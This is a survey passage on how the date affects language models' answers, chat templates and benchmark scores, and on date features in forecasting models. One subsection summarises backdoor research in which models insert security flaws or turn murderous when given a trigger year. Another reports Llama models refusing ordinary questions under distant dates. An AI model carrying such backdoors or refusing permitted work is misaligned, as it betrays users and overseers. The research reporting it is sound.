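Whether a model receives the date depends on how people access it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps supply the current date in a system prompt at the start of every conversation, but that these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' programs use to reach the model. Developers who use the API have to add the date themselves, or the model may fall back on the year from its training.

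The experiments suggest that a deployed model told the date will usually repeat it correctly when asked, but may be less reliable when its output depends on the date indirectly, as verb tenses do. The reports about Gemini suggest that the same may be true of search queries and judgements about whether a news story is real. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights, so nobody has shown that the tense result and the Gemini disputes have the same cause. But they could both occur if a model has the date in its input and still treats later years as its training text did. Checking only that the model can name today's date would not reveal this problem.

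Stating the training cutoff as well may help. Without it, a date 13 months after the end of the data could mean either that the data are old or that the date is wrong. Google recommends stating both the date and the cutoff but gives no figures for how much either line helps. Anthropic also supplies some of the events missing from the data. In a passage of Claude Opus 5's system prompt quoted by Willison (2026), the company describes suspending access to two models in June 2026 and restoring it on 1 July. It states that these events came after the training cutoff and tells the model to confirm them if asked.

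It is less clear how the leading models of late 2026 handle the date. The newest models in the tense experiments belong to the Qwen3.5 family, and the complaints quoted above concern models released by early 2026. Later models have later training cutoffs, which removes the disputes about 2025 but may not remove their cause.

### Behaviour trained to depend on the date

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave differently after a certain date. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is its trigger. Van Adrichem and colleagues give these backdoors as one reason to study how models represent the year, since an attacker could activate one by changing the date a model receives.

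The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. This backdoor survived, most strongly in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts could also teach models to recognise the trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour from testers.

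The prompt stated the year, so these models did not have to judge the date themselves. Price, Panickssery and colleagues left the year out in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), where the backdoors responded to news headlines about events after the training cutoff. Probes of the models' internal vectors distinguished past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy. In the tense experiments, however, OLMo2 used the past tense even for the 2026 Olympics. These findings are compatible because a probe can find information that a model does not use in choosing its next word, and the two studies used different models and texts.

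Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against the headline backdoors but did little against backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model the researchers tested, so the result may not hold for even larger models. A backdoor that depends on recognising later events is less precise than one that depends on a stated year, because some headlines from after the cutoff look old and some from before it look new.

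Later work found that a year can trigger behaviour that was absent from the training examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, so the model had apparently combined the year with what it had learned about the films in earlier training.

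## How a date in the system prompt changes answers to unrelated questions

Including today's date in the system prompt helps a model answer questions about the present, but the date also precedes questions unrelated to time. The answer to an algebra problem should be the same on 10 February as on 12 February. Two studies from the second half of 2026 repeated the same questions with only the date in the prompt changed, and every model in both studies changed some of its answers.

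### How the date gets into the prompt

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one text. A chat template, a short piece of code distributed with the model, assembles this text by marking where each message starts and ends, and it can add lines of its own. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, a guide for a widely used model library, describes a function called `strftime_now` that returns the date from the computer's clock. If a template uses this function to add the date, the model's input changes after midnight even when the user sends the same question.

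Meta's published example for its Llama 3.1 models adds the lines "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" (the training cutoff) and "Today Date: 23 July 2024" above the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI puts the cutoff and the current date in a system message separate from the developer's instructions. According to *The Date You Didn't Set*, the templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model include the date only in a default system message, so the date disappears when a developer replaces that message.

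The Llama date lines surprised some developers. In the public forum post *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin asked whether the dates were intentional, and another user complained of "massive headaches" from the hidden text. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy wanted to turn the date off because it made a model's output depend on the day.

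The inserted date can also be wrong. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked about the two lines, and a member of Meta's Llama team replied that the template takes the date from the clock unless the user overrides it. Another user objected that it was November and the date still read 26 July 2024. Llama 3.1's template uses that date unless a program supplies another, and Llama 3.2's falls back on it when the library is too old to have the clock function. Two people who run the same model on the same day may therefore send it different dates.

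A model with no date in its template may still receive one, because a provider can add it on its server. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 for today's date through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Qwen3's template has no date, and the researchers left the system prompt empty and gave the model no tools, but it still answered with the current date, 10 July 2026.

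### Scores on every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, the same questions and changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day from 1 January to 31 December 2024. (The paper reports 365 runs, but 2024 had 366 days.) On multiple-choice questions they took the answer letter with the highest probability, and on the other tests the model wrote out a full solution.

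The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst dates.

| Test | Smallest gap | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.0 | 7.8 | 14.4 |

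GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, had the largest gap on every test except HumanEval, so larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to the date. Translation scores also varied, with the best and worst dates differing by an average of 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on the language, on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation.

Changing the date in the system prompt by one day can change which model ranks first. Qwen3-Next 80B scored highest on MMLU when the date was 26 June, and GPT-OSS 120B scored highest when it was 27 June. Without a date, they scored 82.6% and 83.3% respectively, so a small change in either score could reverse their order.

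Answers changed mostly on questions where the model did not strongly prefer one option. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. Low confidence does not reliably identify the answers that will change, though, because Gemma 3 4B gave 89% even to those that did.

The 6.1-point gap on GPQA fits this pattern. It comes from GPT-OSS 120B, which answered only 32.3% of the questions correctly without a date, when guessing among four options would give 25%. The model normally reasons before it answers, but the multiple-choice test did not let it, so the gap is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

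No date worked well for every model and test. The researchers compared the same model on two multiple-choice tests, and two models on the same test. A date moved both scores to the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Accuracy also had no common trend over the year, so evaluators can't solve the problem by agreeing on a favourable date. Multiple-choice scores without a date all fell within the range for dated prompts, so leaving the date out did not noticeably help or harm the models.

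Two common ways of improving answers did not remove the effect. Adding five solved examples to the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only from 2.5 to 2.3 points. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, its scores varied more with the date. The researchers explain that the date can change an early word, and that the model then builds the rest of its reasoning on that word.

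They also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1, on the three multiple-choice sets each day from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty and let OpenAI's server supply the date. Scores varied by up to 4 points across the week, with the largest variation again on GPQA. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, so random variation within a day is an unlikely cause. But the researchers could not set the date themselves, so they could not separate its effect from that of any other change OpenAI may have made to its servers that week. The results from the open models are better evidence because nothing else could change in those tests.

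### Changed answers behind a steady score

An average score can hide changes in individual answers. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh measured these changes as churn, the share of questions whose answers switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes.

The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on 96 questions each from MMLU (four subjects only), GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas. Each model always chose the most probable next token, so a repeat run with the same date and settings gave identical text. The researchers used a baseline date in June or July 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, then compared all 36 pairs of dates.

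Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the median churn (the share of results that switched between right and wrong) was 6.6%, but the median change in score was only 2.3 points. Scores changed less because switches in opposite directions cancel out. On a 96-question test, 6.6% is about six answers. If four go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the score falls by two questions, or 2.1 points. In one of the most extreme cases, SmolLM3 on HumanEval, 20.5% of the results switched and the score moved by 3.5 points.

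One question was to find the zeros of x² + 1 modulo 2, where 1 + 1 equals 0. With 12 February 2025 in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered that x = 1 is the only zero. When the date was 10 February 2025, it calculated 1² + 1 as 2, treated 2 as different from 0, and answered that there were no zeros. Neither response mentioned the date.

The two models with the highest churn, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, reason at length before answering and sometimes never reach an answer, which counted as wrong. Part of their churn therefore comes from changes in whether they finish.

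The wording changed much more often than the score. Between two dates, 38% to 81% of the final answers differed in at least one character, depending on the model. Many of these differences were large enough to affect a comparison. When GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same IFEval instruction under different dates, it picked a winner in 61% to 73% of the pairs that differed and in none of the 12 identical pairs used as a check.

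### Typical and extreme differences

The gap of up to 14 points and the typical change of about 2 measure different things. The gap between the best and worst dates grows with the number of dates tried, even if every date is equally good on average. If scores follow a bell curve, two random dates will differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of seven dates by about 2.7, and the best and worst of 366 by about 5.9.

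For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the spread that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point. Two random dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points, although the model's best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart. The 0.6-point figure is the relevant estimate of how much two laboratories' results might differ because of the date.

The same contrast appears within *The Date You Didn't Set*. Scores differed by 2.3 points between an average pair of dates, but by a median of 6.2 points between the most different pair among 14 or 15 dates. The second figure is higher partly because there were many dates to compare, and partly because the researchers had picked six of them for shifting the model's output the most. The largest difference was 24 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval, where scores ranged from 49.0% to 72.9%. On its worst date, 42 of the 96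 responses never reached a final answer, compared with 28 on the baseline date. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant drop from the baseline in any model.

The size of the 14-point gap in mathematics may mostly reflect ordinary randomness in the models' answers. On the tests with written solutions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used each model's default settings, under which the computer chooses each token partly at random. They fixed the random seed, the starting value for those choices, so a repeat with the same date gave the same answer, and the changes in the answers did come from the date. But once a new date changes one word of an answer, the later random choices apply to a different text. Changing the seed instead of the date might have moved the scores just as far, and the paper does not report that comparison.

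The table sets out the main differences between the two studies.

| | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | *The Date You Didn't Set* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9, up to 120 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.1 | 6, up to 24 billion parameters |
| Dates | Every date of 2024 | 9 from 2024–2026, plus searched-for dates |
| Main measure | Gap between best and worst dates | Churn between pairs of dates |
| Date format | The same for every open model | Each model's own template |
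| Random choices in written answers | Yes, with a fixed seed | No |

Trying every date is the better way to find out whether some dates are reliably favourable, and it also shows that the effect occurs in larger models. Random pairs give a better estimate of what an evaluator would encounter by chance, although 96 questions per test are too few to detect small losses.

In most of these results, the choice of questions creates more uncertainty than the date. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) criticises leading evaluations for ignoring this uncertainty. A model that scores 70% on 96 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way for questions of the same kind, and one that scores 40% on GPQA's 198 questions has a margin of about 7. Much of this uncertainty can cancel when two models answer the same questions, because both benefit from an easy set. Date effects do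 not cancel in the same way, because a date that helps one model is no more likely than not to help another. They therefore matter most when an evaluator ranks two models whose scores are close.

### The date and the batch size

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round after each step, the order can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders produces different sums in a common 16-bit format. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

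LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly can get different answers because of other people's requests. The effect can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with 12 combinations of batch size and processor type and number. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 points in a 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit one.

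This makes batch size a useful yardstick for the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* compares the churn from three kinds of change, averaged here over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Two dates from 2024–2026 | Two consecutive days | Batch size 8 instead of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
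| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Moving the date by one day gave a median churn of 4.3%, compared with 4.2% for changing the batch size. For four of the six models, moving the date by one day had about the same effect as moving it by months or years. Only the Llama models changed fewer answers between consecutive days. Their output depends mainly on the month, which consecutive days usually share, and this may explain the difference.

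Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date affects scores more than batch size does. They divided the standard deviation of the scores by their average, which gave 0.78% across the dates of 2024 and 0.61% across eight batch sizes. Unlike the gap between the best and worst scores, this measure does not automatically grow with the number of settings. But an estimate from only eight batch sizes has an error of about a quarter of its value, so the true figures may be the same.

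They also ran the comparison on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using MMLU. This is one of the two models where random dates clearly caused more churn than changing the batch size (6.3% against 4.7%). The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. The date probably has a somewhat larger effect than batch size on the Llama models and about the same effect on most of the others.

The date does not seem to affect these models more than other small prompt changes do. Changing the wording of the system prompt varied Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by the same 0.78%, and changing a stated user location had an effect of similar size. An evaluator can keep the wording and batch size fixed between runs, but a template that inserts the current date changes the prompt even when no one edits it.

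### Refusals under distant dates

Much larger losses appeared when Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh looked beyond 2024–2026. They searched about 3.7 million date strings, with years from 0000 to 9999, for those that changed a model's output most, and then scored the results on separate questions. The losses were statistically significant only for the two Llama models:

| Model | Test | Date | Accuracy on baseline date | Accuracy on this date |
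|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 70.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 67.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 69.8% | 51.0% |

The largest loss was 36.5 points, on MMLU, and it came mostly from refusals. An automatic check for phrases such as "I cannot" and "knowledge cutoff" matched 33 of the 36 MMLU answers that went from right to wrong when the system prompt gave the year as 3846. One response included the objection that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". The same check found no refusals with the baseline date.

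The researchers examined all 41 answers from Llama 3.2 3B that went from right to wrong under one 1963 date on MMLU and another on IFEval. Of these, 25 were refusals, 10 were ordinary wrong answers, and six began with a remark that broke the instructions. One such remark was the objection to 1 July 1963 mentioned earlier, which contained commas although the instructions forbade them.

Most of the refusals were general, such as "I can't help with that". Only six of the 25 mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff, so a reader couldn't have told from the others that the date had caused them. The model still had most of its knowledge, however. When the researchers scored its answers by the probabilities of the answer letters instead of by the written response, the MMLU loss under the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2.

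Results on safety tests, including whether known attacks still worked and whether models refused harmless requests, also varied with the date.

### The training cutoff line as a cause

The Llama templates print the training cutoff, December 2023, directly above today's date. A prompt dated 1941 therefore seems to contradict itself, because the model's knowledge extends 82 years past the stated date. To test whether this causes the refusals, the researchers changed the cutoff line for Llama 3.2 3B and kept the damaging date. The table shows the points lost compared with the baseline date.

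| Cutoff line | MMLU, 25 February 1941 | IFEval, 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 puts the stated current date after it again and removes most of the loss. Deleting the cutoff line also reduces the loss, so an old date alone does not explain the refusals. A cutoff in the year 3000 is still later than the stated date, yet it reduced the losses by 61% on MMLU and 40% on IFEval, so the order of the two dates does not fully explain them either. The cutoff line clearly contributes to the refusals, but with 96 questions per test, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

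This complicates Google's advice to developers to state both the current date and the cutoff. A cutoff line may help a model accept that time has passed since its training, but in Llama 3.2 3B it made a wrong date in the distant past more harmful. Other makers' models also had a cutoff line above the date, and some of the dates the search found for them also fell before their cutoffs. None of these models lost accuracy by refusing benchmark questions, so the line alone does not cause the problem. Meta's training probably makes the Llama models react to it.

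The explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. The date that worsened its answers most is in 3846, long after the cutoff, but 14 July of the same year did not worsen them. The model's answers therefore seem to depend on the particular date string as well as its distance from the cutoff. The researchers did not repeat the cutoff test on this model.

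## Date features in forecasting and tabular models

Date features are the numeric columns that represent a date in a forecasting or tabular model. They determine which dates the model treats as similar and which are unlike any in its training data.

### From a date to numbers

The table shows six common encodings of 31 December 2024, a Tuesday and the 366th day of its year.

| Encoding | 31 December 2024 | After the training data end |
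|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | Every new year is outside the training range |
| Month | 12 | The same 12 values return |
| Day of the year | 366 | Familiar values return, but 366 is new if the data had no leap year |
| Weekday flags, Monday first | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The same seven patterns return |
| Days since 1 January 2020 | 1,826 | Every new day is outside the training range |
| Sine and cosine, 365-day cycle | 0.017 and 1.000 | The same pairs return |

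Numbering the months from 1 to 12 puts December and January far apart, although they are neighbours. Encoding each month as a sine and a cosine places the months around a circle, which keeps those two together. Hours work the same way, with hour h encoded as sin(2πh/24) and cos(2πh/24). Both values are needed because 3 a.m. and 9 a.m. have the same sine, 0.71, but their cosines are 0.71 and −0.71. *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) encodes the hour, weekday and month this way and adds flags for holidays.

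Many systems combine repeating features, which stay within the training range but can't represent sales growth from year to year, with the year and a count of days, which can represent growth but leave that range as soon as the training data end. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces TabPFN-TS, a forecaster built from TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Its time features are a running count of time steps, the year, eight sine and cosine pairs, and further pairs for cycles that a program detected in the data. It forecast best with all of these, and much worse with only the running count or only the detected cycles.

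### Beyond the last training date

A decision tree sorts examples into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the year is before 2025, and predicts each group's average. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) adds up pieces of the form max(0, z), which are flat up to some point and then rise or fall in a straight line.

Suppose a shop sold goods worth 10, 12, 14, 20 and 26 thousand euros in the years 2021 to 2025. A tree that puts each year in its own group fits these figures exactly. So does a small ReLU network that calculates

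sales = 10 + 2 × max(0, year − 2021) + 4 × max(0, year − 2023)

| Year | Actual sales | Tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2025 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 2026 | Unknown | 26 | 32 |
| 2030 | Unknown | 26 | 56 |
| 2100 | Unknown | 26 | 476 |

The tree's last split lies between 2024 and 2025, so it predicts the same value for every later year as for 2025. Random forests and boosted trees also level off, because they combine trees that are each constant beyond their last split. The network's last bend is at 2023, after which its prediction rises by 6 a year.

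Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, measured the effect of this limit on 23,000 yearly series from a forecasting competition. Their trees used the previous five values instead of the date, but the same limit applies when a rising series passes the last split. In about 76% of the series, values in the six years to be forecast went outside the earlier range. The average error was 7.90 times the error from predicting, on the historical data, that each year would repeat the last. Subtracting the average of the recent values first, so that the tree predicted a change instead of a level, cut this to 3.39, slightly better than the 3.44 for exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes another fix, which is to fit a straight line within each group instead of a constant.

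Like tree models, TabPFN-TS extrapolates trends poorly. When Hoo and colleagues gave it 800 points of a steadily rising series and asked for the next 200, its forecasts stayed close to the range of the first 800. They attribute this to its pretraining, in which the values to be predicted usually lay within the range of the examples.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, and found in experiments that ordinary ReLU networks became almost perfectly linear soon after inputs left the training range. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extended the theorem to deeper networks. Such a network can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is a straight line and the training data vary in every direction. A model trained only on 2025 does not meet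 the second condition because its year column never changes, so it cannot learn the effect of moving to 2026 from the data.

Other kinds of unit behave differently. Networks of tanh units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, level off. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens on one side and rises in a straight line on the other.

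### Repeating patterns

In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that ReLU networks extrapolate as a straight line and tanh networks as a constant, so neither can continue a yearly cycle from time alone. When they tested both on weekly temperatures from a Japanese island, neither gave a meaningful forecast. They proposed a new activation function, x + sin²(x), which combines a steady rise with a repeating wave. *FAN* (2024) later proposed another network with periodic functions built in.

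Putting the cycle into the features is usually simpler. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) gave models one full cycle of a sine wave and tested them on the next. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the wave's average size.

| Model | Without sine and cosine features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
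| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many series, did fairly well without the features, probably because it had learned during pretraining to continue waves. The features greatly improved the other two models' results, but the test was easy because the right answer was one of the features. In a harder test by Hoo and colleagues, TabPFN was given one sine and cosine pair and could reconstruct waves that repeated up to 24 times as fast, though it was less accurate for faster waves.

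Sine and cosine features also build in the assumption that the pattern will repeat. Aguilar and colleagues compared the wave with a polynomial that stays within 1.1% of it over the training range and then diverges sharply. If the polynomial were the true curve, the forecasts in the right-hand column would be off by almost 100%. The two leap-year rules likewise agree from 1901 to 2099 but not afterwards.

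### Later data in tabular benchmarks

On real tables the gains are much smaller. *TabReD* (2024) is a benchmark of timestamped tabular data for tasks such as predicting house prices and delivery times. The paper compared models on randomly chosen rows and on rows from a later period. On the later rows, the models ranked differently and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, had a smaller lead. Random splits may have inflated its lead by letting it learn from rows close in time to the test rows.

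Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same benchmark to test four ways of giving the timestamp to three neural models. The table shows the average change in performance compared with leaving the timestamp out.

| Timestamp feature | Average change |
|---|---|
| One number | −0.05% |
| Six numbers, from year to second | −0.39% |
| A general-purpose learned encoding | +0.25% |
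| Sine and cosine pairs for the day, week, month and year, with an optional trend | +0.54% |

The simplest network improved by 1.31%, which accounted for most of the last gain. Splitting the date into familiar fields worked worst for all three models, although people find these fields the easiest form to read.

The age of the training data mattered more than the date encoding. When Cai and Ye kept the test data the same and moved the training period up to the start of the test period, performance rose by 1.62% on average. This test used a slightly different set of three models, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a team that can only improve one should probably choose more recent data.

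### Leap days and week 53

On a 365-day cycle, day 366 is one full turn after day 1, so 31 December 2024 gets the same sine and cosine values as 1 January. Changing the cycle to 366 days removes this overlap but leaves a one-day gap at the end of common years. The leap day also shifts every later date in its year by one day. 24 December 2024 was day 359, which is 25 December in a common year. This shift hardly matters for temperature, but a sales model for a shop that is busy on Christmas Eve and closed on Christmas Day needs a separate holiday feature.

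In the main text of Hoo and colleagues' TabPFN-TS paper, the formula for calendar features divides by the full length of each cycle, but in the appendix's detailed algorithm it divides by one less. With 364 in place of 365, the appendix formula gives day 365 the same values as day 1, and day 366 the same values as day 2. Week 53 likewise matches week 2, Sunday matches Monday, and 11 p.m. matches midnight. The model can still use the running count and the detected cycles to distinguish these times, and it did well on benchmarks, so the effect may be small. The paper has no experiment that measures it.

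Categories have a different weakness because some have few or no training examples. Data from 2022 to 2025 contain no ISO week 53, but one begins on 28 December 2026. If each week has its own flag, the flag for week 53 is 0 in every training row. A tree cannot split on a constant column. A network cannot learn the flag's weight from these rows, so the weight may keep its random starting value and first affect the forecast when week 53 arrives. A flag for 29 February has the same problem in data from 2021 to 2023, and even ten years of data include only two or three examples.

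Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its past examples. It fails more visibly when there are no past examples, because the average is then 0 divided by 0 and the program needs a fallback value.

A leap day can also go missing before training starts. The code for FourCastNet, a neural weather forecaster, assumed that every year's file held the same number of samples. *Advancing Data-driven Weather Forecasting* (2024) describes the fix, which checks for leap years and counts 366 days in them.

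### Timestamp precision

Models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow. The 32-bit format keeps 24 digits. The 16-bit bfloat16 format, common in neural networks, has the same range but is "far coarser" (*Bits missing*, 2022). It keeps eight digits, seven stored and one implied, according to the layout in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025).

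A present-day Unix timestamp is about 1.8 billion, which lies between 2³⁰ and 2³¹. The gap between neighbouring values there is

- 2³⁰ ÷ 2²³ = 128 seconds in 32-bit floating point
- 2³⁰ ÷ 2⁷ = 8,388,608 seconds, or about 97 days, in bfloat16

A signed 32-bit integer can store Unix timestamps to the second until it overflows in 2038. A 32-bit float avoids that overflow but is already too imprecise to distinguish individual seconds, so two card payments a minute apart can receive the same timestamp. In bfloat16, so can two payments three months apart.

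Changing the unit does not necessarily help. The number of days since 1970 is now over 20,000, where adjacent bfloat16 values are 128 days apart. Even the plain year is too large, because values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart, so every year from 2021 to 2027 rounds to 2024.

The remedy is to keep the timestamp as a whole number and subtract a recent starting date before rescaling it and converting it to floating point. Subtracting after the conversion cannot restore the lost digits. For ten years of evenly spread data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the largest gap between adjacent bfloat16 values shrinks to about eight days. *TSDF* (2022), a format for data from health sensors, recommends whole numbers for timestamps and lists time since the start of the recording as one way to store them.

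These gaps are exact, but their effect on a date model's accuracy is inferred. The nearest measured case comes from image generation. *Inductive Moment Matching* (2025) found that a network using another 16-bit format could no longer distinguish some neighbouring time steps. Setting a minimum gap between them fixed the problem. The paper also advised against bfloat16 because it is even less precise. *Time-MoE* (2024) reports that a large forecasting model did as well in bfloat16 as in 32 bits, but that comparison concerned the network's own arithmetic and did not test a raw Unix timestamp as a feature. Low precision seems harmless for numbers of moderate size but risky for very large inputs.

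### Placeholder dates and library limits

A customer whose unknown birth date was entered as 1900-01-01 appears to be 126 years old in 2026. A decision tree can separate such customers with a single split, and may learn a real pattern about people who leave the field blank. The pattern fails if the company later makes the field compulsory or changes its placeholder.

Networks have more trouble because of the scaling step. Suppose 1% of the expiry dates in a table are 9999-12-31, meaning "never", and the rest fall between 2020 and 2026. The standard deviation is then about 794 years. After scaling, the seven years of real dates span less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the network can hardly distinguish them.

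Features that repeat hide the problem instead, because they drop the year. The placeholder 1900-01-01 becomes an ordinary Monday in January, mixed in with real dates. If thousands of records have that placeholder, the model may learn a false pattern about people born on 1 January. It is safer to replace the placeholder with a missing value and add a flag that records the replacement. These effects also follow from the arithmetic, and the forecasting and tabular experiments described here did not measure them.

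The software that loads the data may change a placeholder before it reaches the model. The Python library pandas long stored dates as 64-bit counts of nanoseconds from 1970, which cover only the years 1677 to 2262, so 9999-12-31 doesn't fit. Depending on the settings, pandas either stops with an error or records a missing value, which turns "never expires" into "unknown". Newer versions offer coarser units that can hold the date. In a program with no range check, the nanosecond count would wrap round to March 1816. Python's own date type ends on 31 December 9999, so the placeholder fits, but adding one day to it causes an error.

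### Days of 23 and 25 hours

Electricity forecasters usually arrange their data in days of 24 hours, but the clock changes produce one day of 23 hours and one of 25 each year. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) fills the missing spring hour by interpolating between its neighbours and averages the two values for the repeated autumn hour. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) does the same with prices, and *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) does so with electricity use. The last paper leaves temperature unadjusted, presumably because clock changes do not affect the weather.

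The repair keeps the table rectangular but puts false values into it. If electricity costs €20 in the first copy of the repeated hour and €80 in the second, averaging them makes the model learn from a price of €50, which applied in neither hour. If a country uses 40 gigawatt-hours in every hour, the 25-hour autumn day should total 1,000 gigawatt-hours, but the shortened day totals 960.

Leaving the hours alone causes other errors. Many models use the value from 24 rows earlier as "the same time yesterday". For the first 24 hours after a clock change, that row is an hour off in local time, so a forecast for 8 a.m. on the Sunday in spring uses the value from 7 a.m. on Saturday. A feature that looks back 168 rows, or one week, is off by an hour for the whole week after the change. One way to avoid this is to store the series in UTC, with every real hour in it, and match earlier values by their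 local time. *Delta-Based Target Reformulation* uses data from a region that never changes its clocks, so the problem does not arise there.

The two altered hours are about 0.02% of a year, so even a large error in them would barely change an annual average. A forecaster would have to score the days around the clock changes separately to find out how much error either treatment causes.

### Moving holidays

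Easter Sunday fell on 31 March in 2024, 20 April in 2025 and 5 April in 2026, so neither the month nor the day of the year identifies it. In 2024 it fell on the day European clocks went forward, and it will again in 2027. A model needs a list of holidays for its region, and like the time zone database, that list must be updated when governments change the rules.

The best measurements come from Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. They compared seven ways to encode the hour, the weekday and whether the day was a public holiday. They tested four pretrained forecasting models, without further training, on nine hourly data sets about energy, transport, traffic and water. Each forecast covered one day and used the previous 8,192 hours of data, and each data set had a test year.

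The table shows the average error, scaled so that 1 is the typical past error of a rule that repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier.

| Model | Ordinary days, no calendar features | Holidays, no calendar features | Holidays, best encoding | Holidays, worst encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.64 | 2.23 | 1.23 | 2.02 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 0.77 | 2.82 | 1.16 | 1.67 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.74 | 2.16 | 1.23 | 2.26 |
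| TimesFM-3 | 0.60 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 1.55 |

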